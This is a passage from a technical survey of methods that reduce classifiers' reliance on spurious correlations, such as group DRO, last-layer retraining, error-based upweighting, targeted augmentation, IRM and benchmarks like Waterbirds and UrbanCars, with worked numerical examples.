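Group DRO also assumes that each example belongs to exactly one group. The 16 standard CivilComments groups overlap, because a comment can mention several identities. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) therefore ran group DRO on four groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentioned any identity. This avoids the overlap, but a correlation with one identity can remain.

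### Shifts within a group

Group DRO treats the training examples in each group as representative, which is doubtful for a group of 56 examples. It protects against a set of possible test distributions, called an ambiguity set, that contains every mixture of the training groups. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, enlarge this set by also allowing the distribution within each group to change.

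For each example, the algorithm changes the features that the network passes to its last layer. It moves them in the direction that raises the loss, by at most ε/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the example's group. It then updates the group weights and the network using the changed features. With the same ε, an example in a group of 56 can move about eight times as far as one in a group of 3,498.

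In one test, none of the blond men in the CelebA training set wore glasses, all of those in the test set did, and the group labels did not record glasses. The method reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 59.8% for group DRO, so it can give some protection against an unrecorded change. It still needs group labels for all the training data, and an empty group has no examples to move.

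### Last-layer retraining

A network's last layer computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of features extracted by the earlier layers. If the features describe both the bird and the background, it may be enough to change their weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into deep feature reweighting (DFR), which has two stages:

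1. Train the whole network in the standard way on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group.

The small dataset usually comes from the validation data. A balanced subset of the Waterbirds validation set has 532 images. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new layer on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Because the features greatly outnumber the images, they use a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Retraining on images the network had already seen worked less well than retraining on held-out images.

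DFR requires features that represent the core feature. To check whether standard training produces them, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird pictures in which the background always matched the bird type. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The first network could therefore recognise the birds, but its predictions usually followed the background when the two conflicted.

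These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they may have already learned much about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on images with a simple digit above a more complex picture, as in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. They used logistic regression to predict the picture's class from the features these networks had learned. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training images, accuracy was close to that of a network trained on the pictures alone. When the digit always agreed, accuracy was still high for pictures of digits or clothes, but not for cars and trucks. A shortcut that always agrees with the label in training can prevent a network from adequately learning a much harder core feature.

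Earlier layers may contain information missing from the last layer's inputs. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore select features from all layers and fit the new classifier on them. They report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

DFR is harder with multiple attributes because its small dataset has to include every combination of label and attributes. Even with only two attributes that each agree with the label 95% of the time, getting 100 examples in each of the rarest groups would take about 80,000 held-out examples. If the dataset balances only some attributes, the last layer can still use the others, as Alavi's rule for linear classifiers predicts.

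The features may also be worse. On MultiCelebA, DFR raised accuracy from 19.0% to 28.5% when both attributes were reversed, but lowered it from 58.2% to 46.7% when only gender was reversed. Kim and colleagues conclude that features from standard training are insufficient when there are several attributes. However, the result may partly reflect their choice to retrain the last layer on a balanced subset of the training set, with at most 320 images, all of which the network had already seen.

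### Finding groups from a model's errors

Several methods replace group labels for the training set with guesses based on an early or deliberately biased model. They assume that this model relies on the undesired attribute, so the examples it misclassifies are mostly exceptions to the spurious correlation.

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu and colleagues, trains a network for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and records which training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a new network on all the data, with each misclassified example repeated λ times. On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the recorded errors but only 1.2% of the training set.

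More than half of the errors in JTT's error set were waterbirds on water, which follow the correlation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to waterbirds being rare overall. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six points, so JTT had benefited from correcting the label imbalance as well as the influence of the background. Replacing every error with a random example from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, which suggests that the mix of groups mattered more than the particular images.

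The length of the first training run matters. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked well, but after much longer training the network fits nearly all the training data, and its few remaining errors are less informative. Liu and colleagues chose the length and λ using group labels on the validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5%. Just 119 labelled validation images were enough to avoid this drop.

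*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of the same name, LfF, that trains two networks at the same time. The biased network uses the loss (1 − p^r)/r, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and r is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^r. With r = 0.5, the factor is 0.95 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.32 for one with p = 0.1, so training gives more weight to examples the network already predicts well.

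The other network, which is the one to be used in the end, gives each example the weight

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + own loss).

An example with losses of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with losses of 0.05 and 0.5 gets 0.09. The method is based on Nam and colleagues' observation that networks adopted a shortcut only when the undesired attribute was easier to learn than the core feature. In those cases, the loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on the other examples was near zero.

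*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes EIIL, which divides the training data into environments instead of raising the weight of errors. It uses a reference model and looks for the division in which the labels that go with the same model output differ most between environments. If the model uses only the background, one environment will contain the birds on their usual backgrounds and the other will contain the exceptions. A water background then goes with waterbirds in one environment and landbirds in the other. An invariance method such as IRM can use these environments to train a model that does not rely on the background.

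*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) proves that a reference model using only the spurious features violates the invariance condition as much as possible. EIIL's reliance on such a model is also a weakness. If the reference model uses the core feature, EIIL can reject that feature instead of the spurious ones, as happened in the coloured-digit test by Lin and colleagues. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) likewise warns that overfitting in the first stage of JTT, or inaccurate groups from the first stage of EIIL, can undermine the second stage.

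### Why one reference model may reveal only one attribute

A reference model's errors show which attributes it relies on. If one attribute is easier to learn than the others, an early model may rely on that one alone, and its errors will not identify exceptions to the other correlations.

Multi-Color MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, has two undesired attributes. The colour on the left of the image matches the digit in 99% of training examples, and the colour on the right matches in 95%. If the reference model uses only the left colour, it misclassifies the 100 out of 10,000 examples whose left colour doesn't match the digit. If the two colours vary independently, the right colour still matches the digit in 95 of those 100. Giving the 100 errors more weight can remove the left colour's correlation with the digit, but the right colour remains as predictive as before.

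Test results that Kim and colleagues reproduce from an earlier paper fit this explanation. LfF raised accuracy from 79.5% to 98.6% on images where only the left colour was unusual, but reduced it from 96.5% to 4.7% where only the right colour was unusual. Accuracy also fell, from 20.8% to 5.1%, on images where both colours were unusual. The left colour pointed to the wrong digit in these images, so relying on it less should not have reduced accuracy. The network therefore probably came to rely more on the right colour.

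A reference model that combines two attributes may err only when both are misleading. If each attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time, these errors make up 0.25% of the data. Examples with one misleading attribute then get no extra weight, and the network may memorise the few examples that do get extra weight.

Updating the error set during training might reveal further attributes, but frequent updates made JTT worse even with the single attribute in Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs and 77.1% with one every ten. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with CVaR DRO, which concentrates on a fixed fraction of examples, those with the highest current loss. Because the method kept switching between groups, that fraction included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land at some points in training.

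### Reducing conflict between groups

Kim and colleagues designed a method for handling several known attributes. They define groups by whether each attribute agrees with the label, that is, whether it has its most common value for that label. D attributes give 2^D groups, regardless of the number of labels. In MultiCelebA, young women with high cheekbones and old men with low cheekbones belong to the same group, because gender and age both agree with the label. These two attributes give four groups, compared with eight for group DRO. Each group contains examples of every label, so the model has to solve the whole classification task in each.

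Relying on a shortcut lowers the loss in groups where its attribute agrees with the label and raises it where the attribute disagrees. The method looks for group weights that make these opposing effects cancel. Suppose a model has two parameters, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. The gradient of the loss is (−3, −1) in the group that follows the correlation and (3, −1) in the group that does not. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the combined gradient is (−2.7, −1), so a training step would mainly strengthen the shortcut. With equal weights it is (0, −1), so the step would strengthen only the core feature. Equal weights also reduce the length of the combined gradient from 2.9 to 1.

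The method therefore chooses weights α_g, which are positive and sum to 1, to minimise

Σ α_g L_g + λ‖Σ α_g ∇L_g‖²,

where ∇L_g is the gradient of group g's loss. The model's parameters are trained on the weighted loss Σ α_g L_g, and every few steps the algorithm also updates the weights and increases λ. If the combined gradient reaches zero, no small change to the parameters can reduce the loss of every group at once.

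Minimising the first term of this objective gives more weight to groups with a low loss, the opposite of group DRO. Kim and colleagues argue that this helps when the rarest group is so small that the network memorises it, because its training loss is then low even though its test loss is high. In MultiCelebA, the weight of the group with both attributes reversed rose during training. But if regularisation prevents memorisation and keeps the rare group's training loss high, the first term will lower that group's weight.

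Most of the benefit seems to come from the second term. Averaged over the four groups, accuracy on MultiCelebA was 79.2% with equal fixed weights, 77.3% with only the first term, 82.3% with only the second and 82.9% with both. The method needs every attribute label for every training example. Kim and colleagues also note that some groups often become empty as the number of attributes grows.

### Pruning and latent groups

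Data pruning gives some examples no weight. Mulchandani and Kim found that networks learn a spurious correlation mainly from examples whose core features are hard to learn, so they remove those examples. They train a network briefly and measure the distance between its predicted probabilities and the correct label for each example. They discard the examples with the largest distances, removing the same proportion of each class, and then train a new network on the rest.

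This procedure needs no group labels if the attribute is a weak signal, such as eyeglasses that only a small share of the men wear. Examples with the attribute are spread evenly from easy to hard, so pruning the hardest examples in the dataset also removes the most harmful of these. If the attribute is a strong signal, as in Waterbirds, the hardest examples are mainly those that break the correlation, and removing them would strengthen it. Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels for such data and prune only the hardest examples in the groups that follow the correlation. A dataset with both kinds of attribute would be difficult to prune without labels, because removing hard examples to weaken one correlation could remove the examples that break another.

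Other methods try to discover latent (unlabelled) groups and then apply group DRO or a similar method. Jo and colleagues describe several in their 2025 survey of related work. Some cluster the features a network has learned, in the hope that the clusters correspond to attributes. GIC compares the training set with a reference dataset to identify spurious features, and DISC uses a bank of candidate concepts to divide the data. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) extends group labels from a small labelled set to the training set.

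These approaches reduce the amount of annotation needed but not the number of attribute combinations. Even if every attribute were guessed correctly, the rarest groups would be just as small. Errors can also accumulate across attributes. If each guess is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all ten attributes of an example will be right only about 60% of the time.

### Labels, data and cost compared

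In the table, k is the number of yes/no attributes, and there are two labels. The growth rates for upweighting and SUBG assume that every attribute independently agrees with the label in 95% of examples. Most of the methods also use group labels on validation data to choose their settings. Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings without them lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

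| Method | Group labels needed to train | Data used | Effect of more attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upweighting or resampling | All training examples | All | Largest weight grows 20-fold per attribute |
| SUBG | All training examples | Equal numbers from each group | Data kept shrink tenfold per attribute |
| Group DRO | All training examples | All | 2^(k+1) groups; guaranteed training time grows faster than the square of that number |
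| Hierarchical ambiguity sets | All training examples | All, with shifted features | Same number of groups as group DRO |
| DFR | Small balanced set | All for the features, balanced set for the last layer | Balanced set must cover 2^(k+1) groups |
| JTT | None | All, with errors repeated | Two training runs for any k, but may miss attributes |
| LfF | None | All, weighted by relative loss | Two networks for any k, but may miss attributes |
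| EIIL | None | All, divided into inferred environments | One division for any k, but may miss attributes |
| Kim and colleagues' method | All training examples | All | 2^k groups, each with its own loss and gradient |
| Pruning, weak attributes | None | All but the hardest examples | No additional labels |
| Pruning, strong attributes | All training examples | All but the hardest examples that follow the correlation | More groups to label and prune |
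| SSA | Small labelled set | All, with inferred group labels | More attributes to infer, and rare groups stay small |

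## How data augmentation and invariance training work

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. These copies can belong to groups that have no examples in the original data, which reweighting and last-layer retraining cannot help. Invariance training leaves the examples unchanged and penalises the model for depending on an undesired attribute.

### Why edits need no examples of rare groups

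Suppose a program cuts each bird out of its photograph and pastes it onto water or land, depending on a coin toss. The background then matches the bird type in about half of the edited pictures, whatever the original proportion. The program can make a picture of a waterbird on land from any picture of a waterbird, so the original data need not contain any waterbirds on land.

A second edit that adds or removes the watermark at random does the same for the watermark. Each attribute needs its own type of edit, so 20 attributes need 20 types, whereas balancing would need examples from 2,097,152 groups. If the program uses an independent coin toss for each of the 20 edits to every picture, each combination of attributes is as likely under one label as under the other. A training set of ordinary size will still lack most combinations, but those it contains will be related to the label only by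 chance.

Augmentation works only if the edit changes the attribute. When Alavi used an image generator to replace backgrounds, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background type, compared with the 50% expected if the type were chosen at random. If a background agrees with the label in 95% of pictures, reversing it in a random 14% of them lowers agreement to 82%, and reversing it in 43% lowers agreement to 56%. The edit must also keep the label correct, because edits that make the label wrong weaken the core feature.

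With several attributes, the program also has to combine edits in the same picture. If ten attributes each agree with the label 95% of the time and every picture receives only one randomly chosen edit, each attribute still agrees with the label in 90.5% of pictures, and pictures with many reversed attributes remain extremely rare. In Alavi's logistic model, such single edits shrink the weights of the controlled attributes but do not reduce them to zero.

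### Generic augmentation

Most image classifiers train on altered pictures. Common alterations include random crops, mirror images, small colour changes and masked patches. These make a model less sensitive to details that vary from picture to picture, but mirroring a picture of a duck on a lake leaves the lake in view, so the model can still use it to predict the duck.

Mixup blends two training examples and their labels. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and computes

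x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

In data like Waterbirds, about 90% of random pairs consist of two pictures that follow the correlation between bird type and background. Blending 70% of a waterbird on water with 30% of a landbird on land gives a picture whose background is 70% water and whose label is 70% "waterbird". A model can fit that label from the background as well as from the birds.

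CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area, has the same weakness. In one test, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that CutMix nearly tripled the drop in accuracy on pictures with unusual backgrounds.

### Targeted augmentation

Targeted augmentation changes an attribute that someone has identified, for example by swapping an image's background. Style transfer repaints an image with the textures of another while keeping its shapes, which weakens the link between texture and label. Li and colleagues pasted watermarks onto random training images so that a watermark no longer indicated one class. In medical imaging, researchers can mask the region that contains the shortcut or swap shortcut features between examples during training, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in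 Medical Imaging* (2026).

Randomising everything that differs between environments can remove useful information. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, give the example of wildlife photographs from 243 fixed cameras. The number of trees behind an animal depends on where the camera happens to stand. But the background also shows the habitat, which helps to identify an animal that is blurred or half hidden. For example, a Guatemalan forest rules out wild African elephants because they do not live there.

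Gao and colleagues therefore pasted each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed its species. This varies the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. For microscope slides of possible tumours, they varied the colour of the stain, which differs between hospitals, but not the shapes of the cells. For recordings of bird calls, they mixed each call with background noise from the same region.

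Their analysis of linear regression shows why randomising accidental features reduces the number of environments a model needs. With few environments, accidental features such as the trees correlate with useful ones such as the habitat, and adding more pictures from the same cameras doesn't remove the correlation. Standard training has a high expected error in new environments when there are fewer training environments than features that vary between them. If 100 features vary and only ten are useful, 50 environments are too few, but randomising the other 90 features leaves ten dimensions to learn, for which 50 environments are more than enough.

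Choosing what to preserve depends on judging how the model will be used. For example, a model that relies on habitat will do worse if a species moves into a new one.

### Mixing examples across groups

LISA, a method by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, uses the Mixup formula but selects the pairs. It needs to know each example's label and undesired attribute. For each batch of training examples, it chooses at random between two strategies:

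- Same label, different attribute: it might blend a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land. The label stays "waterbird" while the background varies.
- Same attribute, different label: it might blend a waterbird on water with a landbird on water. The label varies while the background stays water.

Yao and colleagues chose between the two strategies with equal probability on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CivilComments, where they distinguished eight identities, they used only the first strategy. They found the second strategy more useful when the attribute strongly predicts the label. For text, LISA can blend a language model's internal representations of two sentences, since the sentences themselves can't be blended meaningfully.

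Unlike a background swap, LISA depends on examples from rare groups. In Waterbirds, every same-label pair of waterbirds must include one of the 56 waterbirds on land. With many attributes, LISA's second strategy becomes difficult if the two examples have to match on all of them, because the most common combination of attributes among waterbirds is the rarest among landbirds and may not occur there at all.

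### Rewriting text

Edits to text have to change words, because text has no background to cut away. One approach keeps the label and changes a phrase that should not affect it, such as the director's name in a film review. The other, which Joshi and He analysed, rewrites the text to reverse the label, for example by turning "a great film" into "a dull film". The director's name then no longer predicts the label, but neither does any core feature that the rewrite leaves unchanged.

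People wrote many of the early rewrites by hand, and tools such as Polyjuice now generate them. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these rewrites do not depend on the classifier they are meant to improve. That may matter little if training can include many kinds of rewrite. In a natural language inference experiment by Alavi, training on all 12 available kinds worked at least as well as any method of selecting among them.

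### Filling groups with generated images

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can produce examples for rare groups. The simplest method is to describe the group in a prompt, such as "a photo of a landbird on water". But generated images contain subtle traces of the generator that a classifier can learn to recognise.

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) shows that filling the rare groups with generated images creates a new undesired attribute. The table applies this argument to Waterbirds, with enough generated images added to bring every group up to 3,498.

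| Background | Source | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Real | 3,498 | 56 |
| Land | Generated | 0 | 3,442 |
| Water | Real | 184 | 1,057 |
| Water | Generated | 3,314 | 2,441 |

The background alone no longer predicts the bird, but it still does when combined with whether the picture is real or generated. Every generated picture with a land background shows a waterbird, while 98% of real pictures with that background show a landbird. A classifier can learn a separate rule for each source, and it will then still use land backgrounds to predict landbirds in real test images.

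Qraitem and colleagues proved that no set of added images can remove this joint dependence as long as the biased real images remain in the mixture. They therefore separate the two sources, training first on generated images with equal numbers in every group and then fine-tuning on the real ones. Because the real images are still biased, the second stage can reintroduce the shortcut, so they combine that stage with methods such as group DRO. Their prompts name the class and the attribute, so handling several attributes would again require generating images for every combination.

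Other methods edit existing pictures. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, replace the object and keep its surroundings. They start from the images on which a standardly trained model has the lowest loss, most of which follow the correlation. In a picture of a waterbird on water, a segmentation model finds the bird and a diffusion model paints a landbird in its place, guided by an artificial word whose meaning it learned from the landbird pictures. The new picture, a landbird on water, gets the label "landbird".

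When there are several spurious attributes, replacing the object can make them all misleading at once, without anyone having to identify them. The paper introducing the method does not discuss this advantage. For example, if the original picture has a water background and the watermark typical of waterbirds, replacing the waterbird with a landbird makes both misleading. However, the edit must change every core feature and leave no trace that reveals it.

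Yazdan Parast and colleagues discard edits that fail either of two tests based on the original classifier. The probability the classifier assigns to the old class must fall below its average for that class in the training set, and the repainted region must contribute enough to the change. These tests catch pictures in which the generator left the object nearly unchanged. But they would also reject good edits if the classifier relied entirely on the background, because a new bird would not change its prediction.

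In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) avoid naming attributes by grouping the images of each class by their features in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. They assume that images sharing a background or other prominent attribute will fall into the same cluster. A diffusion model learns an artificial word for each cluster, and nearly identical words are merged. The method then generates more images for smaller clusters. For example, clusters of 900 and 100 images would receive new images in a ratio of one to nine.

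Luo and colleagues use the same generator to produce a set with equal numbers of images from every merged cluster, and they retrain the last layer on this set. Some clusters may reflect pose or lighting, and the generator cannot produce a combination that is missing from a class, because that combination has no cluster. The training stage also mixes real and generated images, so the objection by Qraitem and colleagues may apply, although the final layer learns only from generated images.

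*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) instead keeps the object in each training image and generates four new backgrounds for it. Before training on labels, the network learns to give two versions of the same object similar features, and versions of different objects dissimilar ones. Because the versions share only the object, the network has to use the object to match them. It is then fine-tuned with group DRO. Skipping the matching stage lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 92.5% to 89.6%, so most of the benefit came from the rest of the method.

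### The Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues wanted to control several known attributes without labelling them. They expected that simply training one classifier on the original images and all the edited versions together would work poorly, because an edit that weakens one shortcut can strengthen another. For example, style transfer blurs an object's texture but can leave a watermark just as visible or make it stand out more.

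Their Last Layer Ensemble therefore gives each type of edit its own classifier:

1. For each of the k attributes, choose an augmentation that changes it. The unedited images form one further type.
2. Pass all images through a shared network that extracts features.
3. Train k + 1 final layers on these features, each on images of only one type.
4. Train another final layer to recognise which type of edit an image has undergone. This layer's training does not alter the shared features, since they might otherwise come to encode the shortcuts.
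5. For a new image, use the probabilities from step 4 to weight the scores of the k + 1 classifiers.

An image with an unusual texture should resemble the style-transfer images, so the classifier trained on those images gets the most weight. The number of classifiers grows linearly with k, and each adds few parameters.

The difficulty comes when several attributes are unusual at once. In the earlier linear example, the bird has a salience of 2.20, the background 2.94 and the neighbouring object 1.39. If the background and the object are both misleading, the classifier trained on background edits has a margin of 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, and the one trained on object edits has a margin of 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75. Weighting the two equally gives a margin of 0.03, so the prediction is barely correct, whereas a single classifier trained on combined edits would have a margin of 2.20.

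Training the shared network on all the edits can reduce this problem by making the features less sensitive to the attributes. The evidence that the edits conflict is mixed. On ImageNet, with the shared features fixed, replacing the ensemble with a single final layer increased the accuracy lost to changed textures from 61.2 to 66.8 points, but the loss from watermarks rose only from 6.2 to 6.7. In Alavi's theory, the Whac-a-Mole effect arises even when the edits don't conflict.

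### PEEL

The Last Layer Ensemble requires a list of attributes that matter. Alavi's procedure PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn) starts with a longer list of candidates and tests which ones the current model uses:

1. Propose types of edit, such as replacing the background, removing a watermark or changing the colours.
2. Apply each type to images outside the training set. An automatic validator rejects results that seem to have changed the object.
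3. Measure how far each type of edit moves the model's score on average. Keep the types that move it significantly more than "null" edits known to be irrelevant, such as mirroring the image.
4. Audit a random sample of the accepted edits of each remaining type, and drop any type with too many bad ones.
5. Retrain the model with the surviving edits and repeat until no candidate has more effect than the null edits.

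The audit is necessary because the test in step 3 favours bad edits. An edit that replaces the bird with another species will strongly affect any model that recognises birds. Alavi deliberately added such an edit to the candidates, and PEEL selected it in the first round. The audit then removed the edit after finding that all 50 sampled results were bad.

Even if an auditor finds no bad edits among 50, the error rate could be as high as 5.8% (the 95% upper confidence limit). Alavi's audits were automatic and used known image components where possible and otherwise a second model, which can also make mistakes. On CelebA, one audit discarded the edit that directly changed gender, the attribute that PEEL needed to control.

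During retraining, PEEL adds a penalty when the model's predictions for an original image and its edited version differ. This consistency penalty strengthens the effect of good edits, but it also makes bad ones more harmful. If an edit has replaced a duck with a sparrow, the penalty trains the model to treat the two alike.

PEEL can also give an upper bound on a model's error on validly edited images, using fresh test data. The bound is the sum of the model's ordinary error and a second term, which is the rate at which accepted edits change its predictions divided by one minus the audited limit on bad edits. With an ordinary error of 1%, a change rate of 2% and a limit of 5.8%, the bound is 1% + 2%/0.942 = 3.1%, before allowing for sampling error in the first two figures. The bound assumes that the validator's decisions do not favour particular kinds of images. It covers any mixture of images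 with one edit each, but not images with several edits, so it does not guarantee accuracy when several attributes are misleading together.

A variant called MD-PEEL finds candidate attributes by comparing misclassified or difficult images with those the model classifies most confidently. A captioning model describes both sets, and a language model turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "forest background". An image editor then adds or removes the suspected attribute.

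Testing these hypotheses requires a stricter comparison than a mirrored image, because almost any large edit changes the score of an unusually easy or difficult picture. With simple null edits, the procedure wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one forest with another. When the null edits were themselves placebos of the same kind, it wrongly confirmed none.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

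Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), Bender and colleagues' method, uses a diffusion model to search for edits that reverse the current classifier's prediction, rather than choosing from a list of candidates. A teacher then judges whether each edit also changed the correct label.

Suppose a classifier for blond hair relies partly on gender. The search starts with a picture of a blond woman and alters it until the classifier predicts "not blond". If the result is a woman with dark hair, the classifier was right to change its prediction. If the result is a blond man, the classifier used a shortcut. The teacher marks the picture of the blond man as a false counterfactual, and CFKD adds it to the training data with the label "blond". After going through the dataset this way, CFKD retrains the classifier and starts again.

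Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop because the validation data may have the same spurious correlations as the training data. Bender and colleagues therefore measure feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals generated from validation images that the teacher accepts. A high value means the classifier's prediction usually changes only when the label should.

Bender and colleagues argue that CFKD scales to several attributes because each search targets whatever the current classifier relies on, and varied searches can reveal different attributes. CFKD also generates new examples of rare groups instead of repeating a few existing ones. But the searches favour small changes, so they may keep finding the easiest shortcut until retraining reduces the classifier's reliance on it, and they cannot reveal an attribute that the diffusion model cannot alter.

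The teacher is the other limitation. A person can judge the pictures without knowing the shortcut in advance, but can't judge many thousands of them. For large experiments, Bender and colleagues instead used either a model trained on data without the spurious correlation or exact masks of the relevant region. Someone who had either could often solve the problem more directly.

### Invariant risk minimisation

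*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates its method, IRM, with cows and camels photographed in two countries. In one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other, 90% do. This difference is a sign that the background is an unreliable way to identify the animal.

Suppose camels stand on sand equally often. A classifier that uses only the background should then have log-odds of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first country and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single setting is best in both. If the animal's shape is equally informative in both countries, a single classifier based on shape can be best in both. IRM minimises the total loss over the environments, subject to the condition that the final classifier is optimal in each environment for the features it receives.

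That condition is hard to enforce directly, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

minimise over Φ the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(wΦ)‖², evaluated at w = 1.

Here Φ is the whole model, R_e is its average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies its scores. If scaling the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in an environment, the gradient is not zero and the penalty is positive.

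In the pooled data from the two countries, the background agrees with the animal 85% of the time, so standard training on the background alone gives log-odds of 1.73. The gradient is +0.087 in the first country, where the model is overconfident, and −0.087 in the second, where it is underconfident. These gradients cancel when pooled, so standard training leaves the model unchanged. IRM squares the gradients before adding them, which gives a penalty of 0.015λ.

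Giving more weight to the environment with the higher loss would not have the same effect, because the background still matches the animal at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the two countries. Group DRO can avoid this limitation when its groups separate cows on grass from cows on sand, but IRM needs only country labels.

Another method makes the distribution of features the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues caution that this can enforce the wrong invariance. If one hospital treats sicker patients, signs of disease should be more common in its X-rays, and a method that removes this difference may remove those signs.

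IRM has known weaknesses besides the number of environments it may need. A model that ignores its input has no penalty, so only the loss term rules it out. The penalty is not convex in general, so training may stop at a poor solution. The penalty can also fall almost to zero when a large network memorises its training data. If every example has a margin of 10, the gradient in each environment is only about 0.0005, even if the network fitted the exceptions by their incidental details.

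Results with IRM have been inconsistent. Yao and colleagues cite earlier tests in which IRM with reweighting did better than standard training on CivilComments but not on several other datasets, including the tumour slides from different hospitals. They suggest that a penalty that works on one dataset may restrict the model too much on another, or make it too hard to train.

### Penalties for dependence on labelled attributes

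If the training examples have attribute labels, a penalty can act on the attribute directly. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) use such labels in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* to enforce independence conditions that follow from a causal diagram of how the data arose. They report that this improves robustness and can make better use of limited data than ordinary regularisation, even when there is no shortcut.

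In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of pictures with water show waterbirds, compared with 2% of those with land. Even a perfect classifier's predictions are therefore correlated with the background, and a penalty that required them to be independent of it across all examples would push the classifier towards mistakes. One solution is to require independence only among examples with the same label. Another is to reweight the data first so that the label and the background are unrelated.

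With k attributes, a separate penalty for each adds only k terms. But predictions can be independent of the background and of the watermark individually and still depend on the two together. A penalty on the joint dependence has to compare all combinations of attribute values, so it needs examples of the rare ones. Selecting a sufficient subset first, as Zheng and Makar do, can reduce the number of attributes to penalize.

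Some methods remove the attribute from a network's features instead. They find the direction in which the features vary with the attribute and subtract the component along it. This also removes part of the core feature if its direction overlaps with the attribute's. For example, if the bird feature is the vector (1, 0) and the background direction is (0.6, 0.8), the subtraction shortens the bird feature from 1 to 0.8. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95 instead of 0.6, the bird feature shrinks to 0.31.

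*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit the damage with two network branches, one for the label and one for the attribute. The method removes the attribute's directions from the first branch and the label's directions from the second, so that the attribute branch is less likely to contain information about the bird. It needs no attribute labels. Instead, it uses a diffusion model to divide images into concepts and treats as spurious the concepts that most strongly influence a deliberately biased classifier. If that classifier relies on the core feature, the method could remove it. The method also combines all the selected concepts into a single estimated label for each image, which cannot distinguish an unusual background from an unusual watermark.

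## Controlled experiments with several planted attributes

When researchers insert attributes into images, they can choose how often each one agrees with the label and test a model on every combination. Studies since 2021 have inserted two, four, seven or eight attributes into pictures of cars, digits, pets and birds.

### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues published UrbanCars in 2023 because Waterbirds and similar datasets have only one planted attribute. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a smaller object to its right and a background. The label is the type of car, "urban" for classes such as sedans and hatchbacks and "country" for classes such as trucks and vans. The background is also either urban (such as an alley or crosswalk) or country (such as a forest or field road), and the object is either urban (such as a fire hydrant or stop sign) or country (such as a cow or horse). In the training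 set, the background matches the car type in 95% of pictures, and so does the object, independently of the background.

*GRIT* (2025) lists how many training pictures of each car type this produces. The last column gives a ResNet-50's accuracy after standard training, calculated from the average and the losses that Li and colleagues report.

| Background | Object | Training pictures per car type | Accuracy (%) |
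|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 3,610 | 99.2 |
| Reversed | Usual | 190 | 82.3 |
| Usual | Reversed | 190 | 86.4 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 10 | 28.4 |

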